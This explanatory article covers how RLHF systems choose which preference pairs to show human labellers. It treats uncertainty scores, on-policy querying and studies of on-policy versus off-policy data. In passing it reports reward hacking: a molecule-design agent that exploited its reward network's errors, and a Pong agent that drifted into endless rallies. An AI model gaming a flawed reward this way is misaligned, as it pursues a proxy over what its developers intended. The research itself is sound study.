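# Choosing which questions to ask human labellers: criteria beyond uncertainty

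## How a learner chooses which questions to ask people

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training an AI system on a task whose goal nobody can write as a formula. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. In RLHF, people compare pairs of behaviours and say which is better, and a separate model, the reward model, learns from their answers to produce the reward. Researchers have applied RLHF to simulated robots, video games and, most widely, the large language models behind chat assistants.

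Human answers are scarce, and Zhou and Biyik (2026) point out in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* that an answer to a pairwise question carries at most one bit of information. A thousand recorded clips make 499,500 possible pairs, so the learner has to choose which few hundred or few thousand a person sees. Most published rules pick the pairs about which the reward model is least certain. That is a reasonable place to start, but it relies on several assumptions that are often false.

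### The feedback loop

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) scaled the method up to modern neural networks. Their system runs in a loop. The agent acts according to its current policy (its rule for choosing actions), and the system records the resulting trajectories (sequences of states and actions). A selection rule picks pairs of short segments from these recordings. A labeller watches the two clips, each one to two seconds long, and marks one as better, the two as equal, or the pair as impossible to compare. Supervised learning fits the reward model to the answers collected so far. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then changes the policy to raise the predicted reward, and the new policy produces new recordings. The contractors who did the labelling took three to five seconds over a typical query. On eight simulated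 robotics tasks, about 700 answers brought the agent close to the level it reached with the true reward.

For language models, the prompt plays the role of the state and the response that of the trajectory. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual pipeline. Developers first fine-tune the model on written demonstrations, then fit a reward model to comparisons of its responses, then optimise the language model against that reward, with a penalty for drifting far from its starting point. They can run this once on a fixed set of comparisons, or keep collecting new comparisons and updating the models. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, took the second approach with Google's Gemma models. With fewer than 20,000 labels, they matched a fixed-data pipeline that used 200,000. They changed several things at once,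 including how the language model learns from each reward signal, so the tenfold reduction in labels does not measure the effect of query selection alone.

Choosing which data to label is called active learning, and the problem is older than RLHF. Usually the unlabelled data already exist. For example, a hospital has an archive of scans, and the learner only decides which ones a radiologist should look at. An RLHF learner also influences which data exist to be labelled. Its policy generates the candidate pool, the labellers' answers change the reward model, and the reward model changes the policy that generates the next pool.

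Christiano and colleagues trained some agents using only queries gathered at the start of training, so the policy kept changing after the questions stopped. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that had learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played extremely long, repetitive rallies. The reward model had captured part of the goal, and the policy then moved into behaviour that no labeller had judged.

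RLHF also differs from ordinary active learning in that the reward model is used to train a policy, so making it more accurate is useful only to the extent that the policy behaves better. A classifier of hospital scans, by contrast, is the finished product, so the aim is to improve its accuracy.

### A model of the labeller's choice

To learn from an answer, the system needs an account of how answers depend on reward. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $R_1$ and $R_2$ for the total reward of the two segments. The probability that the labeller prefers the first is

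$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}.$$

If the two segments have rewards of 3 and 2, the labeller picks the better one with probability 0.73. This probability rises to 0.95 when the gap is 3 and falls to 0.5 when the rewards are equal. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to make the recorded answers as probable as possible. In the first example, an answer for the better segment adds 0.31 to the loss that training minimises, and an answer for the worse one adds 1.31.

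The formula uses only the gap between the two rewards. Rewards of 103 and 102 predict the same answers as 3 and 2, so comparisons can reveal differences in reward but not its absolute level, as Liu and colleagues note. Many versions multiply the gap by a constant that represents the labeller's consistency. With a constant of 3, a gap of 1 gives a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.73. Christiano and colleagues instead assumed a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random, because people make mistakes at some constant rate even on obvious questions. This caps the predicted probability at 0.95, however large the gap.

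### Scores for uncertainty

An acquisition function scores candidate queries by how much they are worth asking. The learner computes this score for every pair in the pool, or for a random sample of them, and sends the top-scoring pairs to the labeller. Most acquisition functions measure uncertainty, and a good one has to distinguish between two kinds of uncertainty.

Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the true reward, and more answers can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness in the labeller's answer that would remain even if the true reward were known. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot that asks its owner whether it should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. The owner cannot tell the two speeds apart, so the answer is close to a coin toss whatever speed the owner prefers, and the robot's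 uncertainty about the answer is almost entirely aleatoric.

The common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train an ensemble of reward models on the same data and measure how much they disagree, which shows where the data doesn't settle the reward. Christiano and colleagues trained three, each on a different random resample of the answers. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they meant to ask about, had each model predict which segment the labeller would prefer, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most. For large language models, training several full copies takes a lot of compute. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) instead keeps one language model frozen, trains a set of small reward networks on top of it, and measures uncertainty by the standard deviation of their scores. If two networks' rewards differ by the same constant on every response, they still predict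 the same answer to every comparison, so a spread in raw rewards can include disagreement that no comparison would settle. Measuring the variance in predicted answers avoids this problem.

Predictive entropy is a simpler score. Average the members' predictions to get a single probability $p$ and compute

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is 1 bit when $p$ is one half and 0 when the answer is certain. It measures total uncertainty, with the epistemic and aleatoric parts added together.

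Information gain separates them. It is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the reward from hearing the answer. Computed directly, that would mean imagining each possible answer to each candidate query and updating the reward model every time, so a thousand candidate pairs would need two thousand updates. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, avoided this by exploiting a symmetry: what the answer reveals about the reward equals what the reward reveals about the answer. Hence

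$$\text{information gain} = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_{r}\big[H(\text{answer}\mid r)\big],$$

the entropy of the predicted answer minus the entropy expected if the reward $r$ were known. Both terms concern a single yes-or-no variable, and the current ensemble is enough to estimate them. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) gives the same identity as the standard split of total uncertainty into an aleatoric part (the subtracted term) and an epistemic part (the remainder).

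A small example shows how far the scores can diverge. Three ensemble members each give a probability that the labeller will prefer the first segment of a pair.

| Pair | Members' predictions | Predictive entropy (bits) | Average entropy of the members (bits) | Information gain (bits) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| B | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.107 |
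| C | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.027 |
| D | 0.02, 0.02, 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.024 |

Pairs A and B have the same predictive entropy, 1 bit. On pair A, all three members predict a 50% chance of each answer, so the labeller's answer cannot favour one member over another and the information gain is zero. On pair B, two of the members make confident and opposite predictions, and the information gain is about 0.35 bits. A learner that ranked by predictive entropy would rank these pairs equally, even though A is a wasted question and B is the best one in the table. Houlsby and colleagues describe earlier work in which entropy rules failed in this way, repeatedly querying regions of high observation noise.

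Some RLHF methods score pairs by the average entropy of the ensemble members, which is worse still because it ranks pair A highest. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object that this score measures randomness in the human's answers and leads the learner towards the pairs that people find hardest. Ensemble variance does much better here, since it is zero for pair A and highest for pair B. But it still differs from information gain, because it ranks pair C slightly above pair D even though an answer about pair D is expected to yield nearly twice as much information.

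An even prediction therefore does not guarantee a useful question. The lecture slides of Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* make the same point using classical experimental design. For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, one standard score is $\log(1+p(1-p)\,x^\top\Sigma x)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability that the person prefers the first option, $x$ is the difference between the two options' features, and $\Sigma$ describes the remaining uncertainty about the weights. The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when $p=1/2$, but two identical options score zero even then, because $x=0$.

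Estimating information gain requires samples of plausible reward functions, which are easy to draw when the reward has a few parameters and hard to draw when it is a neural network. According to Zhou and Biyik, this is why information gain is the state of the art for low-dimensional rewards while ensemble disagreement remains the most common score overall. Their method confines the uncertainty to a small subspace of the network's parameters, from which the learner can draw as many sample models as it needs.

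*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) collects objections to the formula. One is that information gain is not highest when the learner is completely ignorant. A learner that assigns equal likelihood to every probability between 0 and 1 has an information gain of 0.28 bits, less than the 0.35 bits for pair B. This seems a minor problem for query selection, because the formula measures how much the next answer will probably teach the learner, which is what matters when choosing a question. A more worrying finding, given how noisy human preferences are, is that existing estimators perform close to chance once aleatoric uncertainty is appreciable.

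More data will not always remove epistemic uncertainty, although the term is usually explained that way. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) separates the part that more data of the same kind would remove from the part that only a richer source of data could. If no clip in the pool shows the robot near anything fragile, a thousand more comparisons from that pool may give no information about how much the labeller minds breakages. In RLHF the policy generates the clips in the pool, so such gaps can appear or disappear during training.

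### What ranking by uncertainty takes for granted

Choosing the queries with the highest uncertainty score makes sense if accuracy in the reward model matters equally everywhere, people answer as the model of their choices predicts, each query can be scored independently of the others, and all queries cost the same. Each of these assumptions fails in practice, and the other criteria for choosing queries address those failures.

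A reward model's accuracy matters more in some situations than in others. A reward model for a walking robot may be very uncertain about how people would rank two ways of falling over, but once the robot has learned to walk, the answer will help it little. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that many selection rules choose queries like this, which improve the reward model overall but do little for the agent. One remedy is to favour on-policy data, meaning behaviour that the current policy produces or is likely to produce. Another is to favour decision relevance, meaning how much the answer could change which policy the learner ends up choosing. A question can be on-policy without being relevant to any decision, because the current policy may spend most of its time in situations where every plausible reward favours the same action.

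People also don't always choose as the response model predicts. Information gain discounts questions that the labeller would answer at random, but only if the model predicts that randomness. In the Bradley–Terry model, a question's difficulty depends only on the reward gap, yet a pair with a large gap can still be hard to compare if the clips are too short to follow. Christiano and colleagues offer this as a possible reason why their agent never got past the first level of Qbert on real human feedback. Their labellers could also declare a pair incomparable, and the system then discarded it, so a query with a high predicted value could take up a person's time and produce no data. Query simplicity, meaning how easily and reliably a labeller can answer, is the criterion that addresses these problems.

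Trajectory quality, meaning how good the compared behaviours are by the labeller's standard, affects both the relevance of a question and the reliability of its answer. Early in training, most behaviour is bad. Comparing two bad trajectories may refine the reward model only in situations that a competent policy will never reach. It may also give the labeller an unnatural choice, such as one between a terrible attempt at the task and an attempt at something else entirely, which makes the answer unreliable. Selecting for quality is different from selecting on-policy data, because a poor policy's own behaviour is on-policy but bad.

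Scoring queries one at a time counts the information they share more than once. Suppose the learner sends out pair B twice, or sends two pairs so alike that the ensemble treats them identically. The two answers are worth a total of 0.71 bits when scored separately but only 0.57 when scored together, because the second answer partly repeats what the first revealed. This calculation assumes that the labeller's two answers are independent once the reward is fixed. If the person simply repeats the first answer, the second adds nothing. The overcount can be much larger in a batch of fifty, since the highest-scoring pairs often score well for the same reason. Selecting for query diversity limits this repetition.

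The learner can also consider how much time a query takes. Christiano and colleagues found that, beyond a certain length, the time a person needs to judge a clip grows roughly in proportion to the clip's length. Computing time matters too if the labeller has to wait while the learner searches for the best question. A query that yields slightly less information may therefore be a better choice if it takes less time.

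### Six factors, and how few methods weigh them

A survey by Kaufmann and colleagues gives a similar list of six factors that an acquisition function may need to include: uncertainty, on-policy data, query simplicity, trajectory quality, query diversity and query cost. It also has a table showing which of these factors each query-selection method takes into account. The table has 21 entries, counting three related scores compared in one robotics paper as one. Of these, 19 use some form of uncertainty and the other two select queries at random. The other five factors are much rarer.

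| Factor besides uncertainty | Assumption whose failure it answers | Entries that weigh it, of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy data | Accuracy matters equally everywhere | 3 |
| Query simplicity | People answer as modelled | 2 |
| Trajectory quality | Both of the above | 6 |
| Query diversity | Queries can be scored one at a time | 3 |
| Query cost | All queries cost the same | 1 |

Nine of the 21 entries weigh none of these five. Another nine weigh one, three weigh two, and no entry weighs three or more.

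The count is rough and probably understates what some methods take into account. The survey lists simplicity as a factor for one method based on mutual information but not for a later one based on information gain. These are two names for the same quantity, and the survey itself notes that information gain favours easier questions. The survey also discusses decision relevance under uncertainty instead of giving it its own column, so the nine entries with no further factor include two methods that take into account what an answer would change. One scores queries by the expected value of the information, and the other by regret, which is the performance lost by optimising the wrong reward.

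*DUO*, a method published in 2025, goes further than those in the table by combining an on-policy criterion, a measure of epistemic uncertainty and a filter that groups similar queries to keep the selection diverse. Weighing more factors does not by itself make a rule better, and uncertainty alone does not reliably beat random selection. Christiano and colleagues found that their variance score did worse than random selection on some tasks, and Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) call random selection a surprisingly formidable baseline for language models.

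## Asking about behaviour the current policy produces

One possible reason uncertainty rules perform poorly against random selection is that they send labellers clips of behaviour the agent no longer produces. The policy changes during training while old clips accumulate in the candidate pool, and an old clip can remain highly uncertain simply because no one has labelled it. Limiting questions to clips from the current policy is an easy remedy that works fairly well for simulated robots, but the results for language models are much more mixed.

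### Three ways to measure it

A policy $\pi$ reaches some situations often and others never. Its visitation distribution $d^\pi(s,a)$ is how often an agent following $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. On-policy data are samples from this distribution. For a language model, the prompt $x$ comes from a fixed set, and a response $y$ is on-policy if the current model generated it, meaning $y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)$.

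Language-model researchers often use "on-policy" more loosely. Li and Khashabi (2025, *SIMPLEMIX*) also count responses from the checkpoint at which preference training starts, but point out that these would be off-policy in traditional reinforcement learning once the model has changed. Papers that reach different conclusions about on-policy data may therefore be studying different data.

The most direct way to get on-policy queries is to run the current policy and show labellers what it does. This requires a language model to generate some extra text, or a robot to spend extra time in its environment, which may be the scarcer resource.

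Using recent behaviour is a substitute that takes less computation. Many reinforcement learning algorithms keep a replay buffer, a store of past experience that they train on repeatedly, and the learner can take its queries from only the newest trajectories in it. Slightly older versions of the policy produced those trajectories, so they only approximately match the current policy's behaviour. The match is worst when the policy is changing fast.

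A learner can also take any recorded segment and compute how likely the current policy would be to choose the same actions, $\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$. *DUO* builds a likelihood measure into its selection rule. The sum can be computed for clips from any source, but it ignores how likely the policy is to reach the states in the clip. Suppose a robot turns left at a fork 99% of the time and walks straight ahead in either corridor. A clip from halfway down the right-hand corridor gets a nearly perfect score, although the robot goes there once in a hundred runs. Language models avoid this problem because the prompt is given, but every extra token lowers the total, so ranking by raw likelihood favours short and predictable responses over typical ones.

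### The argument and its premises

The argument against asking labellers about situations the agent no longer meets assumes that the policy improves by using predicted rewards on the states it visits, so errors in the predicted reward elsewhere do not harm it. It also assumes that a label mainly corrects the reward model near the clips it concerns, and that labels are scarce, so labelling other states leaves fewer labels for those the policy visits.

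Hu and colleagues support the first two premises with an error bound in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose the learned reward is wrong by at most $\epsilon$ on average over $d^\pi$. The algorithm also estimates the long-run value of each action, and suppose that this estimate adds an average error of at most $\alpha$ over the same distribution. The total error in the policy's estimated value, again averaged over $d^\pi$, is then at most

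$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}+\alpha,$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward one step later relative to a reward now. With the value of 0.99 that they used in their experiments, an average reward error of 0.01 can become a value error of 1. Reward errors outside $d^\pi$ don't appear in the bound at all. (The proof needs $d^\pi$ to stay the same when the agent takes one more step, which is true of long-run visiting frequencies but not of every definition of the visitation distribution.)

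The bound applies to judging the current policy, but training has to find a better one, which means comparing the actions the policy takes with actions it doesn't take. A reward model could be perfect on $d^\pi$ and badly wrong about the first new action the updated policy tries. On-policy querying corrects such errors only after the new behaviour appears in the recordings and a labeller judges it, so labelling has to continue as the policy changes. The Pong agent of Christiano and colleagues, trained only on questions from the start of training, failed in this way, and Hu and colleagues saw their agents stop improving on some tasks once labelling ended.

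The first premise also needs correcting for algorithms with a replay buffer. These update their value estimates using old experience, so predicted rewards on old states still influence the policy. The third premise needs qualifying because neural networks generalise. The reward model might learn from a comparison of two old clips that falling over is bad, and that applies wherever the agent is now. How much a label helps beyond its own clips has to be tested, and probably varies a great deal between tasks.

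The argument is weakest when the agent is stuck far from good behaviour. For example, a simulated humanoid that is supposed to stand up may so far have only thrashed about on the floor. Every recent clip then shows thrashing, and the labeller can only rank one kind of thrashing against another. If the head is a little higher in some clips, the labeller's answers can guide the agent towards standing, but if all the clips are equally hopeless, the answers give no guidance. A question about a clip of someone standing would at least give the reward model information about the value of standing, but the agent would still have to stumble on standing before that reward could affect its training.

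Hu and colleagues reply that new behaviour should come from the reinforcement learning algorithm, not the query rule. Their algorithm, soft actor-critic, gives the agent a bonus for acting unpredictably, and performance suffered when they removed it. They also argue that querying old recordings turns up high-reward behaviour only by chance. This is a good answer when the pool contains only the agent's own past behaviour, which is usually worse than its current behaviour, but a weaker one when the pool could include demonstrations or the output of a more capable system.

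### Query-policy alignment in simulated control

Hu and colleagues first demonstrated the problem in a toy task where a point agent had to cross a flat square from (1, 1) to (10, 10), moving at most one unit along each axis per step. A simulated teacher compared five-step segments by their distance from the goal and gave the agent only eight answers. They trained the agent with PEBBLE, a widely used algorithm for learning from preferences with a replay buffer, and tested three rules for selecting queries: random pairs, the pairs with the largest ensemble disagreement, and pairs from recently collected segments. The first query was always random. After that, random selection and disagreement mostly picked segments outside the region the current policy was visiting. The agent that asked about recent segments learned markedly faster. Its learned reward didn't match the true one, but it penalised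 detours more sharply, which made it more useful for reaching the goal.

Their full method, QPA (query-policy alignment), keeps a small buffer of the most recent trajectories, ten on most tasks, and picks pairs from it at random. It uses a single reward model and no measure of uncertainty. They tested it on six simulated locomotion tasks and three robot-arm tasks, with five runs each and a simulated teacher that always preferred the segment with the higher true reward. They compared it with PEBBLE and SURF, which both chose queries by how much three reward models disagreed. SURF extends PEBBLE by letting the reward model label extra pairs about which it is confident. The table gives final scores with standard deviations; the last three rows are success rates in per cent. An agent trained on the true reward is the reference point.

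| Task (number of labels) | True reward | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk (100) | 949 ± 22 | 389 ± 163 | 611 ± 171 | 803 ± 133 |
| Walker, run (100) | 832 ± 22 | 234 ± 147 | 400 ± 144 | 468 ± 153 |
| Cheetah, run (100) | 812 ± 60 | 521 ± 162 | 462 ± 168 | 653 ± 109 |
| Quadruped, walk (1,000) | 925 ± 20 | 491 ± 301 | 458 ± 169 | 670 ± 302 |
| Quadruped, run (1,000) | 660 ± 129 | 410 ± 114 | 431 ± 94 | 496 ± 139 |
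| Humanoid, stand (10,000) | 503 ± 86 | 385 ± 124 | 333 ± 166 | 467 ± 32 |
| Unlock a door (2,000) | 100 ± 0 | 74 ± 38 | 51 ± 38 | 80 ± 38 |
| Open a drawer (3,000) | 92 ± 17 | 58 ± 41 | 47 ± 43 | 65 ± 43 |
| Open a door (3,000) | 100 ± 0 | 80 ± 40 | 50 ± 42 | 84 ± 15 |

QPA has the highest average of the three preference-based methods on all nine tasks. Its margins are large on the walker tasks. On the robot-arm tasks, it beats PEBBLE by five to seven points, but most of the standard deviations are around 40. Hu and colleagues also used larger buffers for the arm tasks, of 30 or 60 trajectories. No single arm result is convincing on its own, but the consistent ordering is some evidence for QPA.

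The humanoid results suggest that on-policy questions aren't always enough to help a stuck agent. With 5,000 labels instead of 10,000, QPA scored higher than PEBBLE (79 against 28), but its humanoid still didn't stand, and the agent trained on the true reward scored 503.

QPA differs from PEBBLE in two ways besides query selection. It changes replay so that half of the experience used for value updates comes from the recent buffer. It also cuts each labelled pair of 50-step segments into 20 pairs of shorter snippets that inherit the label, which gives the reward model more training data. Hu and colleagues added the three changes to PEBBLE one at a time. Recent-only selection helped by itself, but combining it with the replay change mattered most, which fits the point that old states influence the policy through replay. The snippets helped on most tasks but not all. In a separate test on the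 two walker tasks and cheetah running, the researchers changed only the selection rule. The queried segments became much more likely under the current policy, and scores rose considerably.

Even that test changes both the pool and the selection method, because PEBBLE picks by disagreement and the recent-only rule picks at random. Hu and colleagues came closer to isolating the pool's effect in a further experiment on the locomotion tasks, where they drew 20% or 50% of QPA's queries from the entire replay buffer and the rest from the recent one. Performance fell in both cases, which is probably the study's best evidence that recency itself improved performance.

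The best buffer size is a compromise. A buffer of 50 trajectories lost the advantage on quadruped running because it contained too much behaviour from earlier policies. A buffer of five was not reliably better than ten, perhaps because clips from so few trajectories look alike. PEBBLE is listed with a query buffer of 100, so the baseline also seems to have discarded its oldest recordings. The main comparison may therefore be between fairly recent and very recent behaviour.

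Nearly all of this evidence comes from experiments with a simulated teacher that never makes mistakes. In the one trial with people, two of them supplied 100 preferences for cheetah running, not counting pairs they skipped as hard to judge, and QPA again learned faster than PEBBLE. The agent trained on their answers ran more naturally than one trained by the simulated teacher, which judged only forward speed and sometimes ranked an agent sliding along on its back above one standing still.

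### Does disagreement beat recency?

The experiments in *Actively Learning Costly Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Eberhard, Metni and colleagues, 2022) include no rule that selects by recency alone. Kaufmann and colleagues nevertheless report in their survey that a variance-based rule did better than recency alone in those experiments, a result that would seem to count against selecting by recency.

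Eberhard and colleagues trained agents to design molecules through a series of small edits. The reward was a chemical property that can be slow to compute, so a neural network predicted it. The "labeller" was a program that computed the exact value for selected molecules. The network was first trained on a public collection of about 134,000 small molecules, none with more than nine atoms other than hydrogen. With 40 edits per attempt, the agent soon built larger ones. If the network was not retrained, its predictions failed on these larger molecules, and when the reward was a measure of how drug-like a molecule is, the agent learned to exploit its errors. Periodically retraining the network on newly generated molecules fixed this, using about 4,000 exact evaluations instead of 200,000.

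One experiment compared three ways of choosing 800 molecules for retraining. The first sampled at random from a mixture of held-out molecules from the original collection and new molecules the agent had generated. The second, which did best, took the molecules on which three networks disagreed most, measured by standard deviation. The third also used disagreement but kept the selection in line with the distribution of the original data.

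That result is compatible with the case for on-policy data and may even support it. Eberhard and colleagues expected disagreement to be highest on molecules unlike the original collection, which were mostly the agent's new ones. Selecting by disagreement therefore probably favoured on-policy data, while random sampling also chose some molecules the agent no longer produced. They also remark that random sampling of visited states can work well in some applications, provided the training data follow the agent's exploration, which is close to what QPA does.

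In the paper's second task, a network that was never updated did as well as the retrained one, within the margin of error. The agent started from a random known molecule and could make only five edits, so it could not get far from the original data. The value of on-policy labels depends on how far the policy moves from the data the reward model already has.

Neither study compares selection by ensemble disagreement with random selection inside the same small buffer of recent behaviour, so the two results don't establish whether uncertainty adds anything once the pool is on-policy. That comparison would be simple to run. Hu and colleagues dropped the ensemble to save computation, and they accept that one might help on complex tasks.

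### Labels on another model's responses

Developers of language models can buy or download large sets of comparisons that people or AI models have already made. The responses in them usually come from other models, so a reward model trained on them may be bad at scoring the responses of the model under training. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) give two reasons for this in *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning*. The new responses can be unlike anything in the reward model's training data. And if the older data consist mostly of careful human writing, nearly all the scores are high, so the reward model has very few examples of bad responses to learn from.

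They tested this on a small budget, using GPT as the labeller. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B, a small open model, on about 3,000 example conversations and had it write four responses to each of up to 16,800 new prompts. GPT scored a small sample of these responses, and they used the scores to train a cheap evaluator, which rated the rest. The best and worst response to each prompt became a training pair. The off-policy version differed only in that GPT scored the original example conversations instead of the model's own responses. Because almost all of these conversations scored high, only 200 of the 3,000 could go into a balanced training set.

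With 1,700 labels on randomly chosen on-policy responses, the final model gained 1.2 points on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a judge model compares responses with those of a reference model. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it gained 1.0 points when the prompt included five worked examples and 0.1 when it included none. The off-policy version used 3,000 labels and gained 0.8, 0.0 and 0.7 points on the same three measures, in that order. An on-policy variant that also spread its questions over dissimilar prompts gained 1.3, 1.3 and 0.5. On-policy labels therefore gave larger gains on two of the three measures with a little over half as many labels, but most of these figures varied by about half a point across runs.

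When Chen and colleagues assumed that the quality of the example conversations was known in advance, 500 well-chosen off-policy labels beat 400 on-policy ones on the same benchmarks. This suggests the imbalance in scores caused much of the trouble with off-policy labels. On-policy labels did better on a harder set of reasoning problems. Without step-by-step reasoning, the model trained using 200 balanced off-policy labels lost 5.7 points, while the one trained using 200 on-policy labels gained 1.3.

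Online preference collection takes the idea further by sending the model's latest responses to the labeller throughout training. Asghari and colleagues achieved their tenfold saving in labels with such a system, and they extrapolate that a million online labels would match a billion fixed ones. That extrapolation goes about fifty times beyond the number of labels they used. Exploration guided by uncertainty about the reward also contributed to the measured saving.

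### Sampling around the current policy

Suppose all responses do come from the current model. A pair of ordinary samples may still be a poor choice, according to Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*. Their analysis uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO reads an implied reward off the model itself:

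$$r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

A response counts as good to the extent that the current model $\pi_\theta$ gives it a higher probability than the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the starting checkpoint. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

For a given pair, let $\Delta^*$ be the true reward gap and $\Delta_\theta$ the gap implied by the model, and let $\sigma$ be the Bradley–Terry curve, which turns a gap into a probability. On average, DPO's update from the pair is proportional to $\sigma(\Delta^*)-\sigma(\Delta_\theta)$, while the update that would raise the true objective fastest is proportional to $\Delta^*-\Delta_\theta$. The two updates can rank pairs differently. If the true gap is 4 and the model implies 1, the error in reward is 3 and the error in probability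 is 0.25. If the true gap is 1.5 and the model implies 0, the error in reward is only 1.5, but the error in probability is larger, at 0.32. Because the curve flattens at large gaps, DPO gives pairs with large gaps too little weight.

PILAF corrects this through the choice of pairs. When the errors are small, the DPO term is roughly $\sigma'(\Delta_\theta)(\Delta^*-\Delta_\theta)$, where $\sigma'$ is the slope of the curve. Drawing pairs in proportion to

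$$\frac{1}{\sigma'(\Delta_\theta)}=2+e^{\Delta_\theta}+e^{-\Delta_\theta}$$

cancels the unwanted slope. The constant 2 corresponds to ordinary pairs from the current model. The two exponential terms correspond to pairs with one response from a version of the model tilted towards high implied reward and one from a version tilted towards low.

In practice, the current model writes both responses for half the prompts. For the other half, the learner blends the current model's scores for each possible next word, $h_\theta$, with the reference model's scores, $h_{\text{ref}}$. One response uses $(1+\beta)h_\theta-\beta h_{\text{ref}}$, which moves it away from the reference, and the other uses $(1-\beta)h_\theta+\beta h_{\text{ref}}$, which moves it towards the reference. The experiments use $\beta=0.1$, which keeps both responses close to the current policy. Generating a pair takes 1.5 times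 the usual computation on average, but the labeller's work is unchanged.

Feng and colleagues tested PILAF on Llama-3.1-8B with a reward model as the labeller. When they collected labels in large rounds, the first round was the same as ordinary sampling, because the current model and the reference were still identical. About halfway through the second round, PILAF reached the final reward of the other methods, which means it would need around 40% fewer labels to match them. It finished with a higher reward than ordinary on-policy pairs (−9.80 against −10.16) and a lower divergence from the reference (25.0 against 35.2). When they collected new labels at every training step, the final rewards were almost equal (−4.88 against −4.96), and PILAF's advantage was nearly all in its lower divergence (15.4 against 21.5).

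Feng and colleagues also began one experiment with a damaged model that had overfitted to a fixed set of off-policy pairs. With ordinary on-policy sampling, the model kept drifting from the reference while its reward gains shrank. With PILAF, training was unstable at first but ended with a higher reward and a much smaller divergence from the reference. Feng and colleagues suspect that mixing in the reference model helped the damaged model get out of a bad region. If so, the mixing is a mild version of the remedy for a stuck agent, which is to show the labeller something slightly different from what the policy currently does. The theory is less useful here, because its approximation is good only when the model's implied reward gaps are already near the true ones.

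### When other models' responses do as well or better

Li and Khashabi argue that earlier comparisons of on-policy and off-policy data often changed the training algorithm along with the data. They used DPO throughout and varied only the source of the responses, with a strong reward model as the labeller. Overall, the two sources were about equal. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached 27.3% when trained on its own responses and 27.9% when trained on those of other models. The model's own responses were better for mathematics (by 5.7 points) and coding (by 7.0), while other models' responses were better for creative writing (by 2.9) and personal recommendations (by 3.3). An equal mixture scored 29.4%, higher than either source alone.

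This may be because a model's own responses to a prompt tend to resemble one another, often down to the opening words. That does little harm when an answer is either right or wrong, but for open-ended requests it leaves many good answers out of the comparison. The on-policy responses in this study came from the starting checkpoint, so the study doesn't test the benefit of sampling new responses as the policy changes.

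Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM*, found that whether on-policy data works best depends on the model and its stage of training. They ran two rounds of DPO with every combination of the two data sources, again with a model as the labeller. The table gives some of the changes in length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score.

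| Model and stage | Score before | Other models' responses | Its own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, first round | 24.6 | +3.1 | +9.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, first round | 8.1 | +12.7 | +5.6 |
| Zephyr-7B, after a round on other models' responses | 20.8 | +3.0 | +12.5 |
| Phi-2, first round | 5.8 | +0.2 | −1.6 |

Llama-3 gained three times as much from its own responses as from other models'. Zephyr at first gained less than half as much from its own responses as from other models', but later gained more from its own. Phi-2 got worse when it trained on its own responses. Sun and colleagues explain these results with two stages. A weak model seldom produces a good response, so comparing its own responses reveals little about what people want, and varied responses from other sources supply the missing information. Once the model can produce good responses, comparisons among them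 become more useful.

This is the stuck agent's problem again, but with better behaviour in the pool, and here the on-policy rule does worse. In a control experiment that helps to explain why, Sun and colleagues also trained Zephyr on responses from Llama-3, which were better but less varied than the usual off-policy set. In the first round, these raised the score by 5.4 points, about as much as Zephyr's own responses did and far less than the varied set did. In the second round, they raised it by 8.6 points, which was between the gains from the varied set and from Zephyr's own responses. Variety seems to have mattered more than the source in the first round. In the second, good responses from another model provided much of the benefit of on-policy data, but not all.

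They propose a test for choosing between the sources. For each prompt, a labeller compares two of the model's own responses with two from the off-policy set, and whichever source wins more often supplies the next round of training pairs. The test identified the better source in most cases. It failed for Zephyr after a first round of training on Zephyr's own responses, when it favoured another such round (+5.5) although other models' responses would have helped more (+8.5). With human labellers, the test adds four queries per prompt before they start labelling training pairs.

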